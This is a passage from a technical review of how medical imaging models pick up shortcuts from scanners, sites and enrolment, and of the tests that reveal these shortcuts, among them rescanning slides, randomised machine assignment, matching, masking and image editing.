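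Weighting works poorly when some combinations are rare, even if none is absent. The effective sample size, $(\sum u_i)^2 / \sum u_i^2$, is a standard measure of the information in weighted data. With the weights above, 1,000 films carry about as much information as 640 unweighted ones. If staff used the portable machine for 98% of diseased patients and 2% of healthy ones, the larger weight would be 25, and 1,000 films would carry only about as much information as 78 unweighted ones. A few unusual patients would dominate the training. Makar and colleagues therefore add a penalty for differences in the weighted distribution of the network's features between the two values of $V$.

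The proof assumes that the nuisance factor and the disease are correlated without either causing the other, and that the nuisance factor is unrelated to the signs of disease among patients with the same label. The example with severe and mild pneumonia violates the second assumption. Weights based only on the diagnosis would leave opacities more common on portable films, so developers would have to calculate weights within each level of severity.

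Reweighting can also leave features that mix disease and equipment, a problem that Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) analyse in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. For example, an AP film enlarges the heart's shadow by 15 to 20%, so a heart that spans 45% of the chest on a PA film would span about 53% on an AP film. A shadow of 53% could be a normal heart on an AP film or a large one on a PA film, and the right interpretation depends on how often the hospital uses each view.

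Puli and colleagues rule out such features by requiring that, in the reweighted data, knowing the nuisance factor adds nothing to a prediction based on the chosen features $r(X)$:

$$Y \perp V \mid r(X)$$

The width of the shadow fails this test, but a width corrected for the view could pass. A model trained on features that pass provably does at least as well as one that ignores the image, however the relation between the nuisance factor and the label changes. The proof assumes constant prevalence, and the setting requires overlap, meaning that every value of the nuisance factor can occur with every label.

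All this depends on having a record of how the images were acquired. Puli and colleagues write that datasets rarely record the relevant details of how hospitals collect X-rays, and they use the parts of the film outside the lungs as a substitute. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), by contrast, describes scanner, site and protocol as routinely recorded in imaging cohorts. Both could be true, since research cohorts usually have more careful records of their scans than public collections of hospital films do.

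Weighting by an inaccurate record removes only part of the association between machine and disease. If the three hospitals recorded the wrong machine for a random 10% of films, weights calculated from the record would make the recorded machine independent of the disease. But the true machine would still be portable for 64% of the diseased and 36% of the healthy, compared with 80% and 20% before weighting, and more data would not shrink the remaining association. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* similarly finds that the bias left by its own method grows smoothly with the noise in the record and persists however large the sample.

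### Separating disease from enrolment

Some recent work doesn't need a record of the nuisance factor because it makes stronger assumptions about how the data arise. *DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies shortcuts that come from how a study enrols people. In one example, the patients with Alzheimer's disease are older than the controls. Brain volume and memory both decline with age even in healthy people, so both appear to confirm a diagnosis that partly reflects age.

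The size of the problem can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Let $S$ be the disease state and $B$ a background factor such as age, each either +1 or −1. In the general population, $S$ and $B$ are unrelated, but the study enrols people so that $B = S$ for 90% of participants. A rule that diagnoses from $B$ alone has an error rate of 0.1. At a new site that enrols people so that $B = S$ for only 10%, the same rule has an error rate of 0.9.

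Suppose doctors also measure $D = S + B + \text{noise}$, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting $B$ leaves $S$ plus noise. The result has the wrong sign only if the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the direction opposite to $S$, which happens 2.3% of the time at both sites. The background factor $B$ therefore helps interpret the measurement, even though it is not itself evidence of disease.

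This calculation uses a known formula for $D$. The general method has to learn the relation from several cohorts (groups of study participants), without knowing anyone's true disease state. It assumes that:

- in suitable coordinates, each disease state forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cluster of patients, whose centre can move between cohorts but whose shape stays the same;
- there are at least three cohorts, and they differ in enrolment;
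- there is enough structure to match each state's cluster in one cohort with its cluster in another, for example because each state's cluster has its own shape;
- a new cohort differs from the others only in directions in which they already differ from one another.

From the way the clusters move between cohorts, the method finds the combinations of coordinates $U$ that enrolment affects. It then subtracts the evidence in $U$ from the total evidence for state $s$ over a baseline state 0:

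$$T_s(z) = \log\frac{p(z \mid s)}{p(z \mid 0)} - \log\frac{p(U \mid s)}{p(U \mid 0)}$$

where $z$ contains all the patient's coordinates. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the data determine $T_s$ up to the naming of the states, and that it does not change with enrolment.

The correction was tested on simulated patients from 12 cohorts, with the link between background and disease reversed in the test set. Without the correction, the AUC for the disease state was 0.043, so the model nearly always ranked sicker patients below healthier ones. With the correction, it was 0.883. In a harder version, where the disease also changed how measurements relate to one another, the correction raised the AUC from 0.265 to 0.825. Correcting for a random direction instead of the estimated one gave little or no improvement. The correction lowers performance when enrolment remains informative.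 In a test set with an even stronger link than in training, the AUC was 0.880 with the correction and 0.995 without it.

The method achieved these results using the true coordinates of each simulated patient. When it had to learn coordinates from the simulated measurements, its AUC under reversed enrolment was only 0.118, or 0.306 in the harder version. The learned coordinates still contained most of the information about the disease, but apparently not in the form the method needs.

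Results on real patients were mixed. In predicting deaths in intensive care, the full method raised the AUC from 0.782 to 0.818 when trained on one American database and tested on another, and from 0.777 to 0.812 when the databases were swapped. An earlier variant did worse than an ordinary model at diagnosing Alzheimer's disease (0.711 compared with 0.738). Zhu and colleagues describe both comparisons as exploratory.

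DISCERN does not solve the problem of scanner traces, because its proof assumes that all the cohorts measure patients in the same way and differ only in whom they enrol. If scanners differed as well, differences in scanners and enrolment would both move the clusters, and the method could not separate the two effects. A stable shortcut would be even harder to remove. If every cohort used portable machines for the same share of diseased patients, the trace would not move the clusters between cohorts, and the correction would leave it in the evidence for disease.

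### Which assumptions can be checked

| Assumption | What it makes possible | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of disease relate to the label in the same way everywhere, and shortcuts do not | Removing shortcuts by comparing hospitals | Compare each feature's relation to the label across sites. This reveals variation, but not whether disease or equipment caused it. |
| The device record is accurate | Matching, reweighting and comparing devices within a diagnosis | Compare a sample of records with equipment logs. |
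| Consistency | Giving "the effect of the device" a definite meaning | Look for different software, settings or machines under one device name. |
| Overlap | Finding matches and calculating weights | Count the patients with each combination of traits, diagnosis and device. |
| Ignorability | Attributing the remaining differences between devices to the devices themselves | The data cannot verify it. Ask staff how they choose a device, and estimate the effect of possible unrecorded traits. Assigning devices at random makes it true by design. |
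| The chosen features do not mix disease and device | Relying on a reweighted model after the hospital's policy changes | In the reweighted data, test whether knowing the device improves the prediction. |
| Acquisition is fixed, disease states form Gaussian clusters, and at least three cohorts enrol differently | Separating disease from enrolment without knowing the true disease states | Compare protocols and enrolment rules. Whether learned coordinates have the required form is much harder to establish. |

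## Imaging the same patient or specimen on different equipment

Comparing images of different people from two machines requires assuming that the people are similar enough. Imaging the same patient on both machines avoids that assumption. If only the machine changes, any change in a model's output beyond the usual variation between repeat images must come from the machine.

### What the comparison estimates

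Let $x_i^A$ and $x_i^B$ be the images of patient $i$ on machines A and B, and let $f$ be the model's score. The effect of the machine on that patient's score is

$$d_i = f(x_i^B) - f(x_i^A)$$

The average of $d_i$ shows whether one machine raises scores overall, but researchers also need to look at the individual values, because a machine that raises half of the scores by 10 points and lowers the other half by 10 has an average effect of zero. The hypothetical network that flagged left-sided lesions on one machine and right-sided lesions on the other passed an independence test, but imaging the same patients on both machines would reveal its dependence on the machine, because every diseased patient's result would change.

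The combined predictor from the three invented hospitals is another useful case. Suppose that a hospital X-rays all its patients on both machines and that half of them have the disease. The predictor gives these probabilities:

| | Standard film | Portable film |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 43% | 92% |
| No lesion | 8% | 57% |

The portable machine adds 49 percentage points to every patient's score, but the AUC is 0.75 on both machines because patients with a lesion score higher than those without one on either machine. At a 50% cut-off, the model classifies every patient as healthy on the standard film and as diseased on the portable one. A developer who compared only the AUCs would conclude that the machine made no difference.

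A change in score between machines does not prove that the model has learned a shortcut, because one machine may produce noisier images that hide lesions, or images unlike any in the training data. If the model has learned a shortcut, both healthy and diseased patients should score higher on the machine that was associated with disease in the training data. Researchers can check this only if they know which machine that was.

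### Scanning volunteers twice

In a crossover study, each volunteer is scanned on both machines, and a random half start on each. The order matters because people and conditions change between scans. For example, a brain-age program estimates a person's age from an MRI scan, and researchers treat a large gap between the estimate and the true age as a possible sign of disease. Suppose a new scanner adds 2 years to the estimate, and volunteers lie more still on their second visit, which lowers it by half a year. If everyone starts on the old scanner, the new one appears to add only 1.5 years. If half start on the new scanner, the difference is 1.5 years in one group and 2.5 in the other, which averages to the correct 2.

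Researchers also need repeat scans on a single machine, to measure how much the output varies when the equipment stays the same. *Ten Years of BrainAGE as a Neuroimaging Biomarker of Brain Aging* reports both kinds of comparison. Twenty healthy people were scanned twice on the same 1.5-tesla scanner within 90 days, and their BrainAGE estimates agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement). Another 60 healthy people, aged 60 to 87, were scanned at both 1.5 and 3 tesla a short time apart, and the field strength affected the estimates.

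The suggested correction shifts the average gap to zero at each field strength. This is reasonable when the same 60 people are in both sets. If two hospitals have different patients, the correction would also remove any real difference in brain aging between the two groups.

Other brain-age models have the same weakness. *Local Brain-Age* describes a network with excellent agreement between repeat scans on one scanner but only moderate agreement between scanners. In *Repeatability and reproducibility of brain age estimates in multiple sclerosis*, Bos, van Nederpelt and colleagues tested three publicly available models. All three gave reliable estimates on repeat scans from the same scanner but different estimates on different scanners.

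Repeat scans are easier to justify with MRI than with X-rays or CT, which expose volunteers to radiation. *Early Evaluation of an Ultra-Portable X-ray System for Tuberculosis Active Case Finding* compared a very small X-ray system with reference equipment. Radiologists rated its images slightly lower (3.71 compared with 3.99), but tuberculosis scores from an AI program did not differ significantly. This is encouraging, but it does not establish that an individual patient would get the same score on both systems. Crossover studies also cannot include patients who are too ill to stand, and these are the patients for whom a model is most likely to have learned the traces that portable equipment leaves in images.

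### Rescanning one glass slide

Repeated imaging is easier in pathology than in patients, who may move, tire or receive a harmful dose of radiation. A pathology laboratory can scan the same glass slide on many scanners, and the tissue hardly changes.

In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) released a public dataset of this kind. They scanned each of 48 slides on five scanners, aligned the scans and cut out ten regions per slide, each 0.8 millimetres square. This gave 480 regions and 2,400 image patches, five per region.

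They first plotted the patches' colours and network features by scanner without using the pairing, and the scanners overlapped heavily. After they subtracted the values for the same region on a reference scanner, the scanners separated clearly in the network's features, and all but one separated in colour too. For example, if brightness varied between tissues with a standard deviation of 20 units and one scanner added 5, the distributions for two scanners would overlap almost completely. Subtracting one scan of each region from the other would remove the variation between tissues and leave differences close to 5.

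Ryu and colleagues measured how much a network's output changes between scanners. They had the network outline cancer and the surrounding tissue in every patch, then compared its outlines of the same region on two scanners using the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. A standard network trained on slides from two of the five scanners had an average Dice score of 84.9% across the ten scanner pairs and 75.6% for the worst pair. The worst pair matters because a patient might move between hospitals that use those two scanners.

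This measure counts agreement even when both answers are wrong. A network that labelled every pixel as background would score 100%. Ryu and colleagues found a version of this problem in training, where rewarding consistency too strongly made networks worse at outlining tissue.

### How far the predictions move

In *UWarp*, Schieb, Hadjadji and colleagues (2025) measured how the scanner affects the predictions of Breast-NEOprAIdict, a model that uses a biopsy to predict whether chemotherapy before surgery will eliminate a breast tumour. They scanned 50 slides on five scanners and chose 100 random points of tissue on each slide. Their alignment program, UWarp, found the same points in the other scans, typically to within a thousandth of a millimetre. The model scored each of the resulting 25,000 patches from 0 to 1, and the score for a whole slide was the median of its patch scores.

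One scanner, made by 3DHistech, disagreed with the others more than they did among themselves:

| | Patches | Whole slides |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, pairs without 3DHistech | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.88 to 0.95 |
| Correlation, pairs with 3DHistech | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
| Mean absolute difference, pairs without 3DHistech | 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| Mean absolute difference, pairs with 3DHistech | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.11 |

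Taking the median over a slide reduced the disagreement but did not remove it. A difference of 0.1 would not matter for a patient with a score of 0.9, but it could change the prediction for one near the cut-off. Scores can also be perfectly correlated and still differ. If a scanner added 0.2 to every score, the correlation would be 1 and the mean absolute difference would be 0.2.

Two sets of scans from the same model of Hamamatsu scanner, made at different resolutions, agreed no better than scans from some pairs of different manufacturers, so the settings may matter as much as the make. Patches packed with cells tended to vary most. Schieb and colleagues measured how much the scores vary but did not compare the predictions with patient outcomes, so they could not determine which scanner's scores were right.

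The largest of these rescanning studies, *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), also measured accuracy. The researchers scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five scanners, two of which were the same model and provided a control. They tested 14 networks, 13 of them pathology foundation models. They used slides from TCGA to train classifiers on top of each network for tumour grade and for three proteins that guide treatment.

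The AUCs were largely similar across scanners, though one scanner was often slightly worse for tumour grade. But the predicted probabilities shifted systematically between most pairs of scanners, so the share of cancers detected and the number of false alarms at a fixed cut-off would depend on the scanner. The two scanners of the same model gave nearly identical results. As in the invented X-ray example, the prediction models could rank the patients in much the same order while giving them different probabilities.

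Thiringer and colleagues also used Fleiss' kappa to measure how consistently each network classified the same patient across the five scanners. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the network and the task. If a network classified half of all slides as positive, its classifications would match between two scanners for 70% of slides at a kappa of 0.4, and for about 93% at 0.85.

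Another test took a slide from one scanner and looked for its closest match among all 384 slides from a second scanner. For one pair of scanners, from Grundium and Philips, the foundation model CONCHv1.5 found the same slide 81.8% of the time, and Phikon-v2 only 25.8%. Virchow2 was also among the weakest models on most such measures, although it had been the best of ten on the original robustness index of de Jong and colleagues, which compares medical centres. Centres differ in more than their scanners, so a good result on one test does not guarantee a good result on the other.

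Stability had little to do with a model's size or age, and the most stable models did not predict best. The ordinary network trained on everyday photographs had the smallest distances between scans of the same slide, but only because it placed all slides close together.

### Models that hold up

Some models perform about equally well on different scanners. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* reports a network whose outlines matched the reference outlines with average Dice scores from 82.9% to 84.6% on five scanners. These scores measure accuracy, so they are not comparable with the agreement scores from SCORPION. A lung cancer model in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer* had AUCs of 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884 on three scanners, mostly from the same slides. Given the results from Stockholm, the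 model's probabilities may still have differed between scanners despite the similar AUCs.

The ranking of models also depends on the test. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* used 112 cases that one hospital had stained and scanned on three scanners. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each scanner's images and tested each classifier on images from an Aperio scanner. CONCHv1.5, among the most stable models in Stockholm, was noticeably less accurate when the training images came from another make of scanner, but UNI-v2 and TITAN were not.

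### Whether a scanner changes every slide in the same way

If a scanner changed every slide identically, a laboratory could measure the change once and subtract it. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, used SCORPION to study how much of the change is specific to the slide. Their method corrects the embedding of one region using the slide's other nine regions as controls:

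1. For each control, find similar tissue in a bank of scans from a reference scanner, and calculate how far the control differs from it.
2. Take the median of those differences as a summary of how this scan departs from the reference.
3. Use a rule learned from pairs of rescanned slides to convert the summary into a predicted shift for the tenth region.
4. Subtract the predicted shift.

With two foundation models, the correction reduced the average distance between a region's embedding and its counterpart on the reference scanner by 16.3 to 38.5%. For each model, the reduction was smaller on scanners not used in training.

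Hou and Huang then replaced the nine controls with regions from a different slide imaged on the same scanner. This removed only 6.3 to 8.9% of the improvement, and some of that loss may be due to the different tissue on the other slide rather than to scanning. Most of what the method can correct is therefore common to all slides from a scanner. Subtracting each scanner's average shift worked about as well when the training data included that scanner, but clearly worse when it did not.

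The correction might also remove biological information, so a smaller distance does not necessarily mean a better diagnosis. Hou and Huang did not test diagnoses, and none of the corrections passed a strict safety check they designed on a sample of this size.

### What rescanning leaves out

A laboratory fixes, cuts and stains the tissue before the slide is scanned. Rescanning the slide doesn't change this preparation, so a model can make the same prediction on every scanner and still identify the hospital from its stain.

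Testing the stain is harder because staff cannot easily stain one section of tissue in 13 different ways. For training, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses the PLISM dataset, which applies the different stains to adjacent sections instead. The dataset covers 46 types of human tissue and all 91 combinations of 13 versions of the usual stain and seven scanners. Two scans of one stained section show the same cells, whereas images of two different stains show neighbouring slices with similar structure but not exactly the same cells.

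Before any further training, seven foundation models picked out the matching location from 256 candidates 75 to 98% of the time when only the scanner differed and 56 to 83% when only the stain differed. The stain may well have the larger effect, but some of the gap must come from the tissue itself. Comparing fixation methods would be harder still, because a laboratory would have to divide the fresh tissue before treating it.

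### Before and after a software upgrade

When a hospital changes its equipment, researchers can compare a model's results before and after. In one such case, researchers ran a commercial AI system called Mia on mammograms from 55,916 routine visits to a breast screening service in north-east Scotland between 2016 and 2019. All five mammography machines were the same model, and nobody altered the AI during the study.

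The first of two problems was that the manufacturer's standard cut-off did not suit these machines. Although Mia's AUC was 0.95, at that cut-off it would have recalled 48.3% of women in the test set for further checks. The service itself had recalled about 5%.

The second problem appeared after the manufacturer had supplied a cut-off for the site. Mia's recall rate jumped at four of the machines, on a different date for each. Each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software, according to the image files. The monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrades and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards, roughly three times as high.

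The upgrade almost certainly caused the increase. The women screened before and after it were different, so a change in who attended could also have raised the rate. That is unlikely, because the change would have had to happen at four machines on four dates, and the first human reader's recall rate hardly changed.

The manufacturer then set separate cut-offs for the old and new software, which lowered the overall recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0%. With these cut-offs, Mia would have found 277 of the 303 cancers in the test set, down from 298, and raised about 16,000 fewer false alarms. Setting the cut-offs required data from more than 16,000 screening visits, and another upgrade could make them wrong again.

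The Scottish results are strong evidence that Mia's scores depend on how a machine produces its images, but they do not show why, because two explanations would produce the same jump in recall. Mia might have used the software's trace as a sign of cancer, which would require images resembling the upgraded machines' output to have been more common among the cancers in its training data. Or the upgrade might have sharpened the images, so that normal tissue looked more like a tumour.

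A British evaluation of Google's mammography AI found a similar pattern without an upgrade. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, report that the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the newer of two Hologic models and 6.3% of those imaged on the older one. The Scottish service also used the newer model. This evidence is weaker because the two models imaged separate groups of women over the same period, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

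### Assigning patients to machines at random

Neither mammography study assigned women to machines at random. If a hospital did so, whatever staff notice but do not record would be unrelated to the machine, apart from chance, so ignorability would hold by design. In the earlier example, staff sent patients with severe pneumonia to the portable machine. Random assignment would remove the misleading 14-point gap, and among patients with pneumonia, opacities would appear on 75% of films from either machine.

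Randomly assigning patients to machines would also show how well a model works when the machine carries no information about the disease. The invented hospital that chose the machine by coin toss in effect ran this trial. The combined predictor would be right for 50% of its patients and the lesion-only predictor for 75%, although the combined predictor was better at the other three hospitals.

The main statistical disadvantage of imaging each patient only once is that the trial needs more patients. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across patients, and one machine raises them by 5 points. A trial with one image per patient would need about 500 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the difference between two images of the same patient has a standard deviation of 8 points, a crossover study would need only about 20.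 But the single-image trial would require no extra images or radiation, so a hospital could run it as part of ordinary care by changing how it books appointments.

For the comparison to be ethical, both machines must suit the patient. Staff cannot take a standing film of someone who is unable to stand, and they should not wheel an infectious patient through the hospital for a study. A patient who can walk would get a poorer image from a bedside machine. A trial comparing portable with standard films could therefore include only patients for whom either was acceptable, and its results might not apply to the sickest patients. Two makes of machine that do the same job are much easier to compare.

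A screening service that can upgrade only one machine at a time could also choose the order at random, which would turn a before-and-after comparison into a randomised one at almost no cost. Four machines, as in Scotland, can be upgraded in only 24 different orders, so a convincing trial would need several services to take part.

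## Tests on images that have already been collected

Most developers cannot image patients twice or assign them to machines at random. They have an archive with one image per patient and an incomplete record of how staff took it. They can still choose which images to test a model on, hide parts of an image, replace the diagnosis with another label or edit the pixels.

### Matching diseased and healthy patients

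In a matched test, researchers pair each film of a diseased patient with a film of a healthy patient who has similar recorded traits, such as age, ward and X-ray machine. These traits are then about equally common in the two groups, so recognising them no longer helps a model. If the AUC falls, the model may have been relying on these traits.

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. They also had data on five patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 variables about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner, the department and whether the order was a priority. Networks predicted all 19 variables from the X-rays better than chance. They distinguished the two most common scanner models with an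 AUC of 1.00, the two most common manufacturers with 0.98, and priority orders from others with 0.79.

For fractures, the AUC was 0.78. The hospital variables alone, without any image, gave 0.89, and adding the image to them brought no improvement. Badgeley and colleagues then took the 207 fracture films in their test data and combined them with about as many films without a fracture, chosen in four different ways:

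| Films without a fracture matched on | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With the fullest matching, the 95% interval was 0.46 to 0.58, so the network was no longer measurably better than chance. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed the problem.

This network had little opportunity to learn what a fracture looks like. Only 572 of the training films showed one. The researchers shrank each film to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and condensed the resulting features to ten numbers. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers.

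Other networks can pass the test. Badgeley and colleagues repeated it on a hip fracture network that William Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide, and the AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls. Gale's team had about twice as many training films and a fracture rate of 12%. They also cropped each film to the hip joint and kept it at a much higher resolution.

The Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on, so the network could be using something that nobody recorded. But to account for an AUC of 0.99, an unrecorded variable would have to separate fractures from other films almost perfectly, and the choice of machine or ward seems unlikely to do that.

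Badgeley and colleagues also simulated a clinician who receives the Mount Sinai network's score and already knows the patient. They combined the score with the other variables using naive Bayes, which treats pieces of evidence as independent and so counts any overlap twice. For comparison, they trained a model on all the evidence together, so it could learn how the pieces overlapped.

| Information about the patient | Without the image | Image score added by naive Bayes | Trained on everything together |
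|---|---|---|---|
| Patient variables | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The network helped the simulated clinician, but less than it could have given the available evidence. The differences in AUC are small, but AUC measures only how well the patients are ranked, and double counting can distort their predicted probabilities without changing their order.

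### What a drop after matching means

Matching can reveal a stable shortcut using data from only one hospital. At each of the three invented hospitals with the same practice, the combined predictor has an AUC of 0.88 and the lesion-only predictor has an AUC of 0.75. In a test set matched on the machine, the combined predictor's AUC falls to 0.67, while the lesion-only predictor's stays at 0.75.

The combined predictor falls below 0.75, even though it uses the same lesion, because the AUC also compares patients on different machines, and in those comparisons the machine still shifts the scores. If researchers compared each patient only with their own match, the combined predictor would also get 0.75. Badgeley and colleagues used the ordinary AUC, so their model could have a weak ability to detect fractures despite scoring 0.52.

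A model that uses no shortcut can also do worse after matching, because the healthy patients who most resemble diseased ones may be the hardest to diagnose. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) examined this in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, using chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They trained text classifiers on discharge summaries from patients' earlier hospital stays to estimate the probability, before the X-ray, of each of 13 findings. Image models did worse among patients with a high estimated probability.

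Wang and colleagues then made the notes uninformative in two ways. In one test, they matched each patient who had a finding with a patient who didn't have it but whose notes gave nearly the same probability of the finding. In the other, they kept all the patients and applied the kind of weights that Makar and colleagues use in training. Performance fell in both tests, but it fell more with matching.

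A model that looks only at the lungs can produce the same pattern. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients have a disease, and that 80% of the diseased patients and 20% of the healthy ones are high-risk. The model flags any film that shows an opacity. Opacities appear in 75% of diseased patients, 40% of healthy high-risk patients and 10% of healthy low-risk patients. The rate is higher in the healthy high-risk group because these patients often have old scars. The model's AUC is 0.80 on all patients, 0.75 after weighting and 0.71 after matching.

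Matching lowers the AUC more than weighting does because it leaves the diseased group unchanged and selects mostly high-risk healthy patients, whereas weighting moves both groups towards the hospital's overall mix. Wang and colleagues therefore leave open whether their models infer a patient's history from the film or whether high-risk patients are harder to diagnose.

Researchers can also match on too much. If they matched on whether the radiologist's report mentions an opacity, the lesion-only predictor would have an AUC of about 0.50, because the matched groups would no longer differ in the sign of disease itself. Matching on how quickly a radiologist read the film would be a subtler mistake, since radiologists may read alarming films first. Badgeley and colleagues excluded from their predictors any variable that was unknown when staff took the film, and the same rule is sensible for matching.

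### Hiding the diseased area

If a model can diagnose pneumonia from a film with the lungs blacked out, it must be using something other than the lungs. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tried this with five findings on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest. They prepared five versions of the films:

- the whole film;
- the film without the lungs, cut along their outline;
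- the film without a rectangle containing the lungs;
- only the lungs, cut along their outline;
- only the rectangle containing the lungs.

The rectangles hide the shape of the lungs, which a lung-shaped hole would still reveal. The researchers trained separate networks on each version and tested all of them on every version.

Networks trained and tested without the rectangle had an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the projection had an AUC of 0.60. The edges of the film therefore contained more information about pneumonia than those three facts.

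Networks trained on whole films did better on all five findings when the lungs were removed than when only the lungs remained. When the films showed only the lungs, cut along their outline, the networks' performance on some findings was close to chance. By contrast, a radiology resident with five years' experience found only 2 of the 35 cases in films without lungs, and one of those was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when only the lungs are removed.

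The masks may explain part of the result. Two lung shapes on a black background look unlike anything in a training set of whole films, so a network might fail for that reason alone. The masks also remove areas where disease appears, including the heart and the space around the lungs where fluid collects. Performance rose considerably when the researchers kept the whole rectangle instead of only the lung shapes.

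Sourget and colleagues also tested the networks on whole films from NIH. Those trained on films with the lungs masked out had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.63, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for those trained on whole films. Most of what the networks had learned from the edges evidently did not transfer, although switching from masked to whole films may have contributed to the drop.

Masking, like cropping, does not remove noise and other traces that cover the whole image. At the invented hospitals, a model that used only the portable machine's noise would have an AUC of 0.80 on whole films, on films without lungs and on the lungs alone. A model can therefore perform well on the lungs alone without detecting disease. Good performance on films without lungs reveals a problem even when the shortcut is stable, but the model may be using the patient's build or posture rather than traces of the machine.

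A second experiment by Sourget and colleagues shows that masking can also give false reassurance. They used 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, from three cameras, to detect glaucoma. Doctors diagnose this disease partly by comparing the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with that of the hollow at its centre. The AUC was 0.78 for networks that saw only the disc, 0.68 with the whole photograph, 0.58 with the disc removed and 0.44 with a rectangle containing the disc removed. These are roughly the results one would hope for.

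The researchers then slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in photographs of eyes with glaucoma and left those of healthy eyes unchanged. The AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0. The networks had apparently learned to treat a large disc as a sign of glaucoma, although size alone does not indicate the disease. The enlarged area also included a little of the surrounding retina, which might have contributed. Hiding the disc could not have separated the effect of its size from that of the real sign of disease, because both are in the same place.

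Saliency maps have a similar limitation. Sourget and colleagues found one network using pacemakers as evidence of an enlarged heart, but they caution that maps of individual images may miss scanner noise. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) combines such maps across a dataset. It ranks image regions by importance for three models: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute. Similar rankings for the tested model and the attribute model suggest a shortcut. The method could distinguish local shortcuts from diffuse ones, but the medical experiments concerned patients' sex, not scanners.

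### Predicting something the image cannot show

Researchers can also keep the images but replace the diagnosis with a label that the anatomy should not reveal. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. They used more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 patients from five clinical sites (Witherspoon, 2025, *Beer, beans, and medicine*). The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

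The clinical centre is one likely source of this success. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) identified the centre with over 95% accuracy from X-rays in the same collection, and found that patients and their outcomes differed between centres. A modest difference in habits between centres would be enough to produce such a result. If 30% of patients avoid beer at one centre and 60% at another of the same size, ranking patients by centre alone gives an AUC of 0.65.

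Hill and colleagues tried to remove such differences, including the machine's manufacturer and the site, but the networks then learned other patterns, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes the attempts as "only marginally successful". The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

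If a network can predict beer drinking from knee X-rays with an AUC of 0.73, then the same AUC for a supposed new sign of disease in those X-rays is weak evidence that the sign exists. But above-chance performance does not establish that equipment is responsible, because a knee X-ray may reveal a patient's sex and weight, and both could be related to drinking beer.

Hill and colleagues also caution that a network's ability to learn a variable does not mean that it uses that variable for another task. Conversely, a network could fail to predict beer drinking and still use a portable machine's trace to diagnose pneumonia, because the trace might be unrelated to beer but strongly associated with pneumonia. A label based on the hospital's workflow would be better for finding that shortcut. For example, researchers could train a network to predict urgent orders among patients who do not have pneumonia.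 Success would suggest that the film contains information about the workflow, but researchers would need another test to establish that the pneumonia model uses it.

### Adding a disease to a film

An editing test changes one thing in an image and measures how the score changes. DeGrave and colleagues did this by hand when they swapped markers between films. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, automated the process for disease, using an image generator to redraw a real chest X-ray with a finding described in a phrase such as "right upper lobe mass".

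Two readers assessed 800 edited films and judged 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight findings tested, they saw the requested finding in 89 to 99% of the films. Emphysema and lung nodules appeared less reliably, so Cooke and colleagues left them out of the later experiments.

They then added one finding at a time to films with no recorded abnormality and measured how four existing models' scores for the other findings changed. If adding fluid around the lungs raises a model's score for a hernia, the model may be treating signs of one illness as evidence of another. All four models' scores changed in this way. Even in Ark+, the least affected, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all the findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

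The test is valid only if an edit changes nothing except the requested finding, and RoentMod's edits often changed more. For most of the other requested findings, the readers also saw an enlarged heart in 35 to 50% of the edited films. For edema (fluid in the lungs), the figure was 92%, which is medically plausible because heart failure often causes edema. A model that reports an enlarged heart on such a film may be right.

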